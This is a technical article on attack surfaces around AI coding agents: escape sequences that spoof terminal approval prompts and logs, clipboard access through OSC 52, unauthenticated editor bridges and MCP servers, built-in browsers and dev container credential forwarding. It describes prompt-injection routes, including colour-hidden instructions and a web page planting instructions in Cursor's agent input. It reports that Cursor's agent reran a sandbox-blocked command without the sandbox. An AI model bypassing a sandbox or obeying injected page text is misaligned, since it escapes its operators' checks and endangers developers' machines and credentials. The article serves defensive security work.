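Approval prompts are a more valuable target, because a developer who misreads one may authorise something harmful. In versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24 of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, a tool could supply a title containing escape sequences, which OpenClaw copied into its approval prompts and permission logs. OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026) describes the result as spoofed terminal output. Someone investigating an incident by reading the logs in a terminal could also see a false record of the developer's decisions.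 VulnCheck's *ANSI Escape Sequence Injection in Approval Prompt* credits KeenSecurityLab and a researcher named Nathan with the discovery.

OpenClaw fixed this by cleaning titles where they enter the program and by widening an existing filter that had recognised too few sequences. The advisory's text lists 2026.3.25 as the first fixed version, but its machine-readable part lists 2026.3.28, so the later version is the safer minimum when checking an installation.

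Untrusted text can also come from places few people think of as input, such as folder names. Claude HUD, an add-on that displays status information in Claude Code, turned the name of the current folder and the address of the current Git branch into terminal links without removing control characters. *CVE-2026-47090* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that an attacker who controlled either value could forge prompts, change colours or write to the clipboard. A click on the link could also send a request to the attacker's server. The flaw affected versions up to 0.0.12, and the developers have since patched the source code.

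Both flaws have modest CVSS scores. OpenClaw's is 4.3 under version 3 and 5.3 under version 4, and Claude HUD's is 4.6 and 2.4. These scores are reasonable for a false display alone, but they don't account for what the developer then approves because of it, which could be as serious as any command the agent can run. A team that fixes only high-scoring flaws will leave flaws like these unfixed.

### Filtering, and what it breaks

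A coding agent is well placed to filter terminal output because it usually captures a command's output before displaying it. A single filter can therefore cover everything that reaches the screen through the agent, and it has to include titles, folder names and the model's own answers. The filter doesn't protect a developer who prints the same file with an ordinary command in another window, so the terminal still needs its own protection.

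The simplest filter makes control characters visible. Trail of Bits recommends replacing every escape character with a placeholder, and Embrace The Red suggests printing all control characters as readable text by default. The rest of each sequence then appears as stray punctuation and digits. The output is ugly, but it shows the reader that someone tried to control the display. A filter that silently deletes the sequences would hide the attempt.

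Many programs instead remove only the sequences that match known patterns. This misses some because escape sequences come in several families with different beginnings and endings, and terminals have added their own over the decades. A pattern written to remove colours leaves cursor movements in place, and OpenClaw's filter was too narrow in a similar way. Output also arrives in pieces, so a filter that checks each piece separately can miss a sequence split across two.

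Replacing the escape character avoids most of these problems. However, some terminals also accept an older set of single-character controls that work without it, although Trail of Bits states that every sequence modern terminals recognise starts with that character. The backspace character, which is not part of any sequence, can also hide text. A careful filter therefore allows only certain characters, such as printable text, tabs and line breaks, and makes everything else visible.

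Filtering terminal output also breaks legitimate displays, and Git's developers argued for more than a year about whether that was acceptable. Git, the version-control program that most coding agents use, prints messages from the remote server with the prefix "remote:" when it downloads a repository. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-52005* (2025) records that Git passed these messages to the terminal unfiltered, which let a malicious server hide or misrepresent information.

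Schindelin (2025), in *Sanitize sideband channel messages*, proposed letting colours through and making other control characters visible, except tabs and line breaks. Git for Windows adopted the change, but nearly all the reviewers of the main project thought it too likely to break existing uses. One of them, brian m. carlson, pointed out that many servers run build tools on the code they receive and send the output back to the user. That output can include clickable links and progress bars, which erase and redraw a line. The filter would garble both, and users would struggle to see why, because the same tools display properly on their own computers.

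Carlson also argued that the fix belonged in the terminal, because people encounter the same sequences when they connect to an untrusted server or print a downloaded file, where a filter in Git would not protect them. Schindelin answered that a terminal cannot distinguish sequences Git produced deliberately from those it merely passed on. Carlson believed that output could reach the terminal's input only through reporting features such as title reporting, and that all major terminals had disabled them. The iTerm2 flaw disproved this 15 months later. The flaw had to be fixed in the terminal, as Carlson would have wanted, but until then only a filter in the program that printed the text would have protected users.

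AlmaLinux's patch for an older version of Git includes the filter but leaves it turned off. In March 2026, Schindelin added a way to list the kinds of sequence to allow. Git 2.55, released in June 2026, blocks most control sequences from remote servers by default but still allows colours.

Colour is a doubtful exception for a coding agent. Schindelin thought it highly unlikely that colours could play an essential part in misleading Git's users, for instance by hiding crucial information. Three months later, Trail of Bits used colour to hide an instruction from an agent's user. An agent can avoid this by removing the colours from untrusted text and adding its own, but the developer then loses the red and green of a test report unless the agent recognises the report and recolours it.

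Some terminal features, like iTerm2's remote sessions, have to accept commands from the output, so the terminal can't rely on filtering and must check where each message came from. One method is to give the genuine helper a random secret at the start of the session and ignore any message without it, because a file from an attacker would not contain the secret. This kind of check cannot protect against a hostile remote computer, which runs the genuine helper and can read its secret. VPN Central reports that iTerm2 3.6.10 hardened both the opening exchange with the helper and the shutdown of the session.

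None of these defences stops plain text that tricks the user. In the debate over Schindelin's patch, Git's maintainer, Junio Hamano, said that a malicious server could ask users to open another window and paste in a command, and that some would do it. Another reviewer, Phillip Wood, thought Git should still prevent remote text from passing as a message from the local program, because people are more likely to trust local messages. A coding agent can prevent this confusion by marking every line that came from a tool or a server and filtering out cursor movements that could erase the mark.

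## Clipboards shared between the agent, the terminal and the person

A clipboard is temporary storage that the desktop provides for moving text, images and files between programs. Developers often use it with coding agents, for instance to copy an error message from a browser into the agent's prompt, or a command from the agent's answer into a shell. They also use it to copy passwords and access keys.

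Read access to the clipboard lets a program see whatever the developer copied last, and write access lets it change what the developer pastes next, which might be a command or a web address. Write access alone gives a sandboxed program no power over the host, but if the developer pastes the program's text into a shell outside the sandbox, it runs with the developer's full rights.

Rules about files and networks don't cover either case, because they apply to folders and network destinations, while the clipboard is shared by every program in the developer's login session. It can hold text copied from any of them, including the password manager. Apple's Universal Clipboard also shares its contents between a person's Mac and iPhone, and Windows can synchronise them across devices through a Microsoft account.

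### Access on macOS, Windows, X11 and Wayland

On macOS, a background service manages the clipboard, which Apple calls the pasteboard. A reply in *Sandbox Permissions for Clipboard Monitoring and Modification in a macOS App*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, calls clipboard monitoring "eminently achievable" on a Mac. It adds that iOS already had privacy controls for this and that macOS might get them too.

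Apple announced such a control in May 2025. According to MacRumors' *Apple to Block Mac Apps From Secretly Accessing Your Clipboard* (2025), Apple told developers to prepare for an alert when a program reads the pasteboard, unless the user has just done something the system recognises as pasting. A program could still check what kind of data is there without setting off the alert. The announced alert covers only reading, so it would not help a developer if a program replaced their copied text.

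Windows lets ordinary desktop programs in the same session read and change the clipboard without asking. A sandbox's developer can remove this access from a group of processes, but must do so explicitly. X11, the older display system on Linux, is equally open. The program that copied the text keeps it and supplies it to any program connected to the display that requests it.

Wayland, which has replaced X11 on most Linux desktops, normally gives the clipboard only to the window with keyboard focus. Clipboard managers, which keep a history of copied items, need an additional protocol that only some Wayland desktops support.

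A sandbox can block all these direct routes. A Linux container without the desktop's display socket cannot access the clipboard directly, and a Seatbelt profile on macOS can deny access to the pasteboard service. But the terminal program runs on the host and has its own clipboard access, which the sandboxed program may be able to use through the output it sends to the terminal.

### Copying through the terminal with OSC 52

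Programs use the escape sequence OSC 52 to request that the terminal write text to the clipboard or report its contents. OSC, short for "operating system command", is a family of escape sequences. Dickey (2022), who maintains xterm, traces OSC 52 to patches that Joe Allen wrote for a text editor. Dickey adapted Allen's sequences for xterm, and developers of other terminals later copied them.

OSC 52 lets developers copy text from a remote computer to their own clipboard. A text editor running over SSH cannot access that clipboard directly, but its output reaches the developer's terminal. The editor can include the copied text in its output as an OSC 52 sequence, and the terminal then puts the text on the local clipboard. terminfo.dev's *Clipboard access (OSC 52)* notes that this needs no special tools on either computer.

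An agent in a container is in much the same position as that remote editor, so OSC 52 is useful there too. But a file that a test happens to print can trigger the same request, as a folder's name could in the Claude HUD flaw.

Reading the clipboard takes one more step than writing to it. The terminal sends the contents back as input, so the attacker needs a running program to receive them, such as one on a remote computer. A text file that contains the request cannot receive the contents.

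### The Warp case

Warp is a terminal with built-in coding agents. From April 2021 until May 2026, it carried out OSC 52 requests to read or write the clipboard without asking the user. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-48725* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.1 (high) and says a malicious remote computer, or any other source of terminal output, could exploit it.

Researchers at the security company Superagent tested this in Warp on macOS. Pelaseyed (2026), in *When Terminal Output Owns Your Clipboard*, explains that examining the source code and network traffic would not have been enough to confirm the behaviour, because it takes place in the running program. The researchers therefore used software to control Warp through its window and displayed text containing the requests. The requests could both read and write the clipboard, and no confirmation prompt appeared.

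Warp's fix denies both reading and writing the clipboard through OSC 52 by default. Warp's *All settings reference* also lists a setting that permits only writing and one that permits both. The remote editor only needs to write, so most people who need OSC 52 have no reason to allow reading.

The CVE record gives the build of 6 May 2026 as the first fixed version, but the release notes for that build don't cover clipboard access. Warp's *Changelog* (2026) first lists the new setting on 20 May, along with a banner that tells the user when Warp has blocked a request. Both appear as improvements, with no mention of a vulnerability. Anyone checking an installation can avoid the uncertainty by requiring the 20 May version or later.

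The CVE record appeared on 24 June, and OpenCVE recorded no exploitation then. OpenCVE's automated advice for people who could not update was to turn off OSC 52 in Warp, but affected versions had no setting for this. Pelaseyed found no reliable workaround. An agent can still protect its users by removing OSC 52 requests from the output it displays, as Pelaseyed recommends to toolmakers. The filters that make control characters visible already do this.

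### Default permissions in current terminals

Most other terminals distinguish between reading the clipboard and writing to it. The table shows what terminal output may do by default. The entries for Warp and Ghostty come from their makers' documentation, and most of the others come from terminfo.dev's *Terminal Security*.

| Terminal | Read the clipboard | Write to the clipboard |
|---|---|---|
| Warp (fixed versions) | No | No |
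| Ghostty | If the user agrees | Yes |
| kitty | If the user agrees | Yes |
| WezTerm | No | Yes |
| iTerm2 | No | Yes, possibly after asking |
| Apple's Terminal | No | No |

Published comparisons of these defaults are not fully reliable. terminfo.dev lists reading as blocked in Ghostty, but Ghostty's documentation describes a prompt. For iTerm2, one terminfo.dev page lists writing as allowed by default and another lists it as requiring the user's approval. terminfo.dev (2026) also reports that all 12 terminals it tested in May 2026 support writing, but the test checked only that each terminal stayed responsive after receiving the sequence, so a terminal that ignored the request would pass. The setting in the installed version is better evidence than any of these lists.

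The common default of allowing clipboard writes and restricting reads suits people who worry mainly about stolen passwords. It works less well for users of coding agents, because they often paste commands and may not reread one they copied a moment ago. Warp's default is safer for them but adds a step for anyone who copies from remote sessions.

Some agents also read the clipboard. In January 2026, Google's developers added an option to Gemini CLI that pastes through OSC 52. Some users had no other way to paste, according to *Add setting to support OSC 52 paste* (scidomino, 2025). The option is off by default, and the terminal may show a warning before it sends the text. A developer who silences that warning by allowing all reads also lets every other program whose output reaches the terminal read the clipboard.

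A prompt for each request avoids this, but OSC 52 has no standard way for the terminal to report that the user refused. kitty's *Copying all data types to the clipboard* describes a newer sequence that lets the terminal report a refusal and also carries images, which developers increasingly give to agents. In April 2026, Warp added support for pasting images into its input box for command-line agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

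### Virtual machines and remote desktops

A virtual machine's clipboard is separate from the host's unless someone connects them. Oracle's virtual machine program, VirtualBox, can share the clipboard from the host to the guest (the system inside the virtual machine), from the guest to the host, or in both directions. Sharing is disabled by default and requires installing Oracle's Guest Additions, a set of helper programs, in the guest.

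A virtual machine's one-way clipboard settings protect against different risks. The host-to-guest setting lets the developer paste an error message into the virtual machine and stops programs inside it from changing the host's clipboard, but those programs may see a password the developer copied for another purpose. The guest-to-host setting keeps secrets copied on the host out of the virtual machine, but lets a program inside it choose what the developer pastes on the host. For an agent that runs unfamiliar code, disabling clipboard sharing and moving text through a shared folder is safer than either setting, though less convenient.

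Other products have different defaults. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine included with some editions of Windows, shares the clipboard in both directions unless its configuration file turns this off. VMware disables copying and pasting by default for virtual machines on its ESXi servers, but its desktop products normally allow it once VMware's helper software is installed.

Microsoft's Remote Desktop also shares the clipboard by default, so a remote computer that runs an agent can receive what the developer copies locally. The developer can switch this off before connecting, and an administrator can forbid it for everyone. On recent versions of Windows, administrators can limit sharing to one direction or to certain kinds of data, such as plain text.

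None of these settings affects OSC 52. Developers often run an agent in a virtual machine that has no desktop and connect to it over SSH. The agent's output goes to a terminal on the host, and the terminal's own settings determine whether that output can reach the host's clipboard.

### Pasting into a shell

Once the text is on the clipboard, the remaining safeguards apply when the developer pastes it. A terminal traditionally sends pasted text to the shell as if the developer had typed it, so a command followed by a line break runs at once. One example, from terminfo.dev, is a web page that hides an extra command in the text a visitor copies.

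Bracketed paste prevents this by having the terminal add a marker before and after the pasted text. The shell can then insert the text into the command line and wait for the developer to press Enter. The program that receives the text has to turn this mode on. Current versions of zsh, fish and bash do so automatically, but minimal shells and some older interactive programs don't. The terminal also has to remove any end marker from the pasted text, or the shell would treat whatever follows the marker as typed input.

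Bracketed paste gives the developer a chance to read a command before it runs, but it doesn't make the command safe. A long command can be hard to follow even when read carefully. In an agent's input box, bracketed paste also stops a pasted line break from submitting the prompt. Once the developer submits it, though, the model receives any instruction hidden in the pasted text as part of the developer's request.

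Some terminals also warn before a suspicious paste. Ghostty shows a confirmation prompt when text contains line breaks or otherwise looks unsafe, but by default it treats any bracketed paste as safe, so a developer with a modern shell will rarely see the warning. Turning that exception off restores the warning but also interrupts many harmless pastes. A warning based on line breaks also misses a harmful command that fits on one line.

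Since macOS 26.4, released in March 2026, Apple's Terminal can warn about a paste based on where the text came from and block it until the user confirms. The warning is aimed at ClickFix, a kind of fraud in which a fake error message or human-verification page persuades people to copy a command and run it themselves (Help Net Security, *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning*). Wardle (2026), in *No Paste for You!*, examined the mechanism with a debugger and found that the pasteboard service reports both the program the text came from and the program receiving it.

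Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* lists chat agents among the sources that can trigger the macOS alert about pasting into Terminal, along with websites, email and messaging apps. But the alert appears only for people who don't regularly use Terminal. acodega's *macOS Tahoe 26.4* adds that the alert doesn't depend on the content of the pasted text and never appears on a Mac with common developer tools installed, such as VS Code or Docker, so almost no one who runs a coding agent will see it. A separate Apple check blocks commands containing known malware, but it can't detect a harmful command written for one project.

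For important commands, terminfo.dev suggests pasting into a plain text editor first. This shows hidden lines and any change to the clipboard since the developer copied the text, without running anything.

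## Local servers that connect an agent to the editor

Many coding agents can get code and error messages directly from the developer's editor. An editor extension runs a small server, called an editor bridge, on the developer's computer, and the agent connects to it. The bridge usually runs on the host with the developer's full rights, so a program that connects to it may gain access that a sandbox would deny. For part of 2025, Anthropic's bridge accepted connections from any web page the developer visited.

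### What a bridge carries

An agent in a terminal can read the project's files, but it can't tell what the developer is looking at. The editor tracks which file is open, which lines the developer has selected and which errors its background analysis has found. When a local server passes this information to the agent, the developer can select a function and ask why it fails without naming the file or copying the error.

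Claude Code also uses its bridge to act on the editor. According to Anthropic, it opens proposed changes in VS Code's comparison view, where the developer can correct them before accepting. It can run code in a Jupyter notebook through VS Code. A notebook is a document that combines text with pieces of code, called cells, and their results. It keeps data in memory between cells, so the agent can test code on data the developer has already loaded.

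Google's Gemini CLI has a similar bridge with fewer powers. Its specification for editor plugins (Gemini CLI, 2025) covers open files, the cursor, selected text and proposed changes, but not running code. Gemini CLI passes at most 10 file names and 16 KB of selected text to the model. Gemini CLI's *IDE Integration* describes a second way to connect, the Agent Client Protocol, for editors such as Zed. With this protocol, the editor usually starts the agent and exchanges messages with it directly, so no server waits for connections.

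### The Model Context Protocol and WebSockets

Both bridges use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that agents also use to work with issue trackers and databases. The agent gets a list of tools and the inputs each one needs from the MCP server, then forwards the model's tool calls to the server.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent starts the MCP server as a child process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the text channels every program has. This doesn't suit an editor that is already running when the agent starts. MCP also allows a server to run independently and accept web requests on a network port, as Google's bridge does.

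Anthropic's extension instead uses a WebSocket, a connection that starts as a web request and then stays open so that either side can send a message at any time. This suits an editor well because the extension can report a new selection as soon as the developer makes it. But browsers also let scripts in a web page open WebSockets.

### CVE-2025-52882 in Claude Code's extensions

The extension listened only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which other computers cannot reach, but it did not check which program was connecting. Any program on the same computer could therefore connect, including a browser running untrusted scripts from websites.

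Browsers normally contain those scripts with the same-origin policy. A page's origin is the protocol, host name and port it came from, and the policy stops a page from reading data that belongs to another origin. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains that the policy does not restrict WebSocket connections. The browser reports the page's origin when it opens the connection, and the server must decide whether to refuse. Anthropic's extension accepted connections from any origin, so any page that found it could use it as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own permissions on another party's behalf.

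Anthropic's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Claude Code Improper Authorization via websocket connections from arbitrary origins* (2025), distinguishes VS Code and editors derived from it, including Cursor and Windsurf, from JetBrains editors, including IntelliJ and PyCharm.

| Editors | Affected versions | First fixed version | What a malicious page could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code and its derivatives | 0.2.116 to 1.0.23 | 1.0.24 | Any file, the list of open files, selected text and reported errors |
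| JetBrains editors | 0.1.1 to 0.1.8 | 0.1.9 | Selected text, the list of open files and syntax errors |

In the VS Code group, a web page could also run code, but only if the developer had a notebook open and accepted a malicious prompt. Datadog Security Labs call the flaw critical and state that an attack needed only a visit to a website. That is true of reading files, which they demonstrated, but Anthropic's account is more precise about running code because it includes the two extra conditions.

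The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.8 (high), based on a network attack that requires no account and only passive involvement from the user. The score reflects serious damage to the confidentiality and integrity of data, but none to the system's availability.

Anthropic released the fix on 13 June 2025 and published the advisory ten days later. It also withdrew the vulnerable versions from the extension stores. The extension updates itself, but the old version can keep running until the developer restarts the editor.

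### Why a random port is not a password

The extension chose its port at random, which gave little protection because a script on a web page could try the possible ports one after another. Anthropic's current documentation gives a range of 10000 to 65535, or 55,536 ports. A script that made 1,000 attempts a second would cover that range in about 56 seconds and find the server in about 28 seconds on average.

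A random 128-bit token has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion guesses a second, finding it would take about 5 × 10^21 years on average. Each additional bit doubles the average search time, and the token has 112 more bits than the port number.

A port number isn't secret. A program can get a list of the ports in use from the operating system, or guess a port and confirm it by connecting. Random ports are still useful because they let several editor windows each run a bridge without port conflicts.

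### The token and the callers it separates

The fix added a token. Each time the extension starts, it generates a new token and writes it to a lock file in the developer's Claude settings folder. Claude Code reads the token from that file and presents it when it connects. A web page cannot read files on the computer, so it cannot get the token.

Only the developer's account can read the file that holds the token. This also keeps out other users of the same machine, who could connect if the server relied on a local port alone. The connection is not encrypted. Anthropic argues that encryption would add nothing, since any process able to capture the traffic could also read the token from the file.

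The token does not distinguish Claude Code from other programs running under the developer's account, possibly including the commands that Claude Code runs in its sandbox. Those commands can read files by default, so network isolation has to keep them from reaching the bridge. On Linux, bubblewrap can give a command its own network, where 127.0.0.1 refers to the sandbox instead of the host. Developers who open local ports so that tests can use a database should also hide the folder of lock files from the sandbox.

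Google's specification requires a token too, which the plugin must check on every request. The specification places the token in a file in the system's temporary folder but doesn't specify the file's permissions. Accounts on a Linux machine often share that folder, so the plugin's author has to restrict access to the file. Gemini CLI also rejects a bridge if the agent's current folder is outside the project open in that editor. This check prevents mix-ups between editor windows but doesn't authenticate anyone.

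### The same error in other local servers

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers. Its own local server accepted requests without authenticating the sender, so a web page could make a visitor's browser send requests that the Inspector would carry out. This flaw, CVE-2025-49596, has a severity score of 9.4. The Inspector can start programs, so an attacker could run code without needing an open notebook. According to Datadog Security Labs, the flaw was reported on 26 March 2025 and fixed in version 0.14.1 on 13 June, the same day Anthropic fixed the editor extensions.

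Cursor repeated the error in its Cloud Agent, which works in a container on a remote server. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-61613* describes how, in sessions with a browser, a web page could connect to an unauthenticated agent service inside the container and run code there. The attacker could not get from the container to the developer's own computer, but could reach the repository, credentials and GitHub access tokens that Cursor had put in the container for that session. Cursor fixed this on 31 March 2026 by requiring authentication.

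The same-origin policy partly protects servers that use ordinary web requests, but an attacker can bypass it with Domain Name System (DNS) rebinding. DNS translates host names into network addresses, and the owner of a name can change its address. If an attacker points a malicious site's name to the visitor's own computer, the browser treats a local server as part of that site. The server can detect this because the request still carries the site's name, whereas a genuine local request normally names the local computer.

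The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of June 2025 already required servers that accept web requests to check the origin of every connection for this reason. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification of July 2026 also requires them to refuse connections from an invalid origin with error code 403. Anthropic's extension used a WebSocket, which is not one of the protocol's standard connections, so the rule did not formally cover it.

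Even the official libraries for building MCP servers did not at first provide this protection by default. Mondoo's *GHSA-9h52-p55h-vw2f* reports that the Python library left it off by default, and Mondoo's *GHSA-xw59-hvm2-8pj6* reports the same for the Go library. The Rust library did not check the host name before version 1.4.0, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-42559*. A developer who used one of these libraries with its default settings and added no authentication could therefore build a server open to the attack that the specification warns about. The Python and Go libraries now turn the protection on by default for typical local servers. Servers that communicate through standard input and output were never open to this attack, because they have no port for a web page to reach.

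### Browsers built into coding tools

Some coding tools now include a browser so that the agent can preview a web application or read documentation. A page in this browser is less isolated from the agent than a page in an ordinary browser, and the tool may give the page abilities that an ordinary browser would not.

On 29 October 2026 the security company Forever Security disclosed flaws in the browsers built into Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. The security company calls the pattern EMBRACE. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) lists three rules that ordinary browsers enforce: a page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser controls the address bar. Each of the five products broke one of these rules.

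The most serious result was in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, where a malicious local page could read files across the developer's disk and send them to an outside server. Codex did not confine local pages to the project folder, and the other two did so only incompletely. The developer had to click a link to the page, but the agent could supply that link while setting up an unfamiliar project.

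In Cursor, a web page could put instructions directly into the agent's input, and the developer then had to press Enter once to approve a command. In Forever's test, Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, and the agent then ran it again without the sandbox, although nothing on the page had told it to. Whether this works depends on the model.

A flaw in Copilot let a page show a trusted site's address in the address bar, and the agent received the same false address that the developer saw.

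Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, gives the makers' responses as they stood on 30 October.

| Product | Reported | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 27 July | No fix. OpenAI did not answer Forever, but told The Register that it knew of the problem and was working on it |
| VS Code | 10 September | No fix. Microsoft declined the report |
| Claude Desktop | 23 July | Anthropic declined the report, then accepted an equivalent one that Noma Security filed a day later. It has not stated whether a fix exists |
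| Cursor | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October, without an advisory or a version number |
| Copilot | Not before the fix | GitHub found and fixed the flaw itself in version 1.1.29, on 13 October |

Microsoft and Anthropic declined the reports because the developer had already accepted a workspace trust prompt, which asks whether to enable editor features that can run code from a folder. Forever's Gal Weizman told Zorz that everyone accepts the prompt because the tools are unusable otherwise, and that it gives "zero protection". Cornelißen points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and benefits from the attention. Still, two makers changed their products, and OpenAI acknowledged the problem in its own.

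Standalone browsers with built-in agents have related problems. Researchers at the University of Washington studied seven and found that four gave attackers ways to bypass the same-origin policy. In their test on ChatGPT Atlas, one website stole information from another site embedded in it.

Cornelißen advises developers not to open other people's local pages in the built-in browsers of Codex and VS Code until both have fixes. An ordinary browser restricts such pages much more. It is also safer for entering passwords, because its address bar is harder to fake.

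### Designing a bridge

A bridge should require a secret token from every caller, including callers on the same computer. Some developers have put this off. A third-party VS Code extension listed in Archestra's *MCP server to expose VS Code editing features to an LLM* can run shell commands. According to its description, authentication would help, but the unsettled state of MCP's authentication rules is an obstacle. A local bridge doesn't need to wait for those rules, since Anthropic's fix needed only a random value in a protected file.

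The origin check is a useful second barrier if a token leaks. It can't replace the token, because only browsers report a page's origin reliably. Other programs can omit the origin or invent one. The MCP specification requires servers to refuse an invalid origin but lets them accept requests without one, such as those from command-line agents.

A server with fewer tools gives an intruder less to use, whether the intruder works through prompt injection or through another program that holds the server's token. Google's specification defines only two tools, which open and close a view of proposed changes. Anthropic's server has more, but Claude Code shows the model only two, one that reports errors and one that runs notebook code. This limits what a prompt injection can request, but Claude Code does the filtering, so another program that holds the token can still call the server's other tools.

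Anthropic hides the bridge from Claude Code's list of MCP servers because it needs no configuration, so an organisation that approves tools by name could overlook it. A rule that stops Claude from reading a file also keeps selected text from that file out of the prompt, but it does not stop the error-reporting tool, which an administrator has to block separately.

The editor should ask the developer for approval before a tool runs code. If only the agent asks, an intruder who connects in its place bypasses the prompt. Claude Code's bridge adds the proposed code to the notebook as a new cell, scrolls to it and has VS Code ask the developer whether to run it. Approving the tool in Claude Code's own settings does not skip this step. The code also has to be visible, because a developer can otherwise approve a command without seeing it. In Cursor's case, the page showed the developer a harmless-looking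 button labelled "Start setup" and hid the command for the agent.

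## Remote editor sessions and dev containers

Some developers move the agent, the project and part of the editor into a container or onto another machine, and keep only the editor's window on their own computer. The two parts of the editor stay connected, and Microsoft warns that a compromised remote machine could use the connection to run code on the developer's computer. This matters because many developers treat the setup as a sandbox for the agent.

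### One editor in two places

When a developer connects VS Code to a remote machine, VS Code installs the VS Code Server there. The server reads and writes the project's files, starts terminals and runs most extensions, while the window on the host displays the results and takes the developer's typing. Microsoft's *Remote Development FAQ* describes the same arrangement for machines reached over SSH, for containers, and for the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux inside Windows. Cursor also works this way.

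The split lets code completion, error checking and debugging use the tools installed beside the code, so the developer doesn't need to install them again on the host. Extensions run in separate processes called extension hosts, and Microsoft's *Extension Host* lists local and remote hosts for a remote session. Themes and other extensions that only change the interface run locally and can read local files. Most others run on the remote side.

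The window can send the server requests to save a file or start a debugger. The server and the programs around it can also send the window requests to open a file, show a panel, open a link in the host's browser or supply a password. Microsoft designed its extension API to hide the difference between local and remote, so most extensions work in either place without changes. An extension on the remote machine can therefore use features of a window that has the developer's full rights on the host, which makes the window a possible confused deputy.

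Most of the documented protections are for the remote machine. The connection runs through SSH or Docker's channel, and the server gets only the rights of the account the developer signed in with. Over SSH, each new connection to the server must present a random key that only that account can read. These measures help prevent unauthorized access to the server, but they don't protect the local editor window from an attacker who already controls the server.

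### Microsoft's warning and the use of remote sessions as sandboxes

Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code Remote*, the page where developers install the SSH extension, tells them to connect only to secure machines whose owner they trust. It explains that an attacker who controls the remote machine could use the editor's connection to run code on the developer's own computer.

GitHub's *Securing developer workspace*, by contrast, recommends local and remote dev containers, among other options, to separate development tools from the host, and Microsoft's own FAQ lists improved security among the benefits of remote development. This advice and the warning address different dangers, and a coding agent that runs unfamiliar code can face both. A container stops a careless command or an ordinary malicious package from touching the host's files, while the warning is about an attacker who controls the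 remote side and sends requests back through the editor.

*VSCode's SSH Agent Is Bananas* (the "agent" is the VS Code Server), a post by the hosting company Fly.io, observes that a model running its own code will change the developer's system settings as readily as the project. It recommends running the code remotely on a clean, disposable Linux machine, which Fly.io sells. Warski (2026), in *Secure & Dangerous Claude Code + VS Code setup*, chose a dev container so that Claude Code could work unattended without leaking a private SSH key or reading files outside the project.

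Calif's *Vibe Hacking* describes a test attack for a client in which Calif took over a server that was supposed to be completely isolated. A developer was using Cursor to work on that server, and Calif found a path through the editor connection to the internal network. Calif reports that, with the default settings of Cursor or VS Code, a compromised server can run commands on the developer's computer.

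Calif proposes that the editor ask for approval before a remote extension opens a terminal on the local machine or sends keystrokes to one. Calif says Microsoft has suggested that it will not change the extension to provide the expected isolation. Microsoft can fairly say that it built the extension for trusted machines and warned users of this, but the warning doesn't help developers notice when a machine they own has become untrustworthy because an agent installed a malicious package on it.

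### What an attached editor brings into a dev container

A dev container is a container that holds a project's development environment, while the editor window runs on the host. A settings file in the project describes the container and lists the extensions to install in it. Microsoft's *Developing inside a Container* presents dev containers as a way to give a project a well-defined set of tools that a whole team can share.

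When VS Code attaches to the container, it also connects the container to several services on the host. Microsoft's *Sharing Git credentials with your container* covers the Git, SSH and GPG connections. Microsoft added connections for Docker credentials and the display in version 1.75.

| Connection | What it is for | What a program in the container could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Editor command socket | Opening files in the window from the container's terminal | Send commands to the editor on the host |
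| Browser helper | Opening links in the host's browser | Make the host open an address |
| Git credential helper | Signing in to Git servers over HTTPS | Obtain a password or token |
| SSH agent | Signing in to Git servers and other machines with SSH keys | Use the developer's loaded keys |
| GPG agent | Signing commits, to show who made them | Sign as the developer |
| Docker credential helper | Downloading private container images | Obtain credentials for the image store |
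| X11 or Wayland display | Showing the container's graphical programs on the host's desktop | Interact with the desktop, to a degree that depends on the display system |

Each connection is useful. The credential helper, for example, saves developers from signing in to GitHub again in every new container. But together, the connections give programs in the container access to many of the things developers hope to keep from an agent.

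DevPod, another tool for running dev containers, supplies Docker credentials unless the developer turns this off, but forwards GPG keys only on request.

### Using a key without being able to copy it

SSH keys come in pairs. A server stores the public key, and the developer proves possession of the private key by using it to sign data from the current connection. An SSH agent, which is unrelated to coding agents, is a background program that holds unlocked private keys and makes these signatures, so the developer doesn't have to type a passphrase for every connection. It never discloses the private keys.

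Forwarding makes the SSH agent's socket available inside the container. When Git in the container signs in to a server, the request for a signature goes to the host and only the signature comes back. A malicious program in the container therefore can't copy the key to use after forwarding ends. While forwarding lasts, the program can sign in wherever the developer's keys work, and any code it pushes will remain after the developer disconnects. Forwarding would keep the private key from leaking, as Warski wants, but the coding agent could still use it.

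A credential helper protects less because signing in over HTTPS requires sending a password or token, which the helper must give to whichever program requests it. A malicious program can copy that secret and use it from elsewhere until it expires or someone revokes it.

The defaults for SSH agent forwarding also differ by type of remote session. For dev containers, VS Code forwards the agent automatically if one is running, as it typically is on macOS. For remote machines, Microsoft's *Remote Development Tips and Tricks* tells developers to enable forwarding themselves and suggests limiting it to specific hosts.

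The same page recommends a separate key for development machines, so that someone who steals it can't reach everything else. A separate key helps less when the SSH agent is forwarded, because a forwarded agent offers every key it holds. When VS Code connects using a passphrase-protected key, it automatically adds that key to the agent, so the agent may hold more keys than the developer expects.

### CVE-2021-31213

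In 2021 a flaw in VS Code's Dev Containers extension, then called Remote - Containers, showed that the settings of a dev container need as much scrutiny as the code inside it. VS Code can download a repository, build its container, install the project's dependencies and attach the editor in one action. Hammond found that an untrusted repository's own settings could change how Docker started the container. They could give the container access to parts of the host, including the socket that controls Docker, and code from the repository could then gain full control of the computer.

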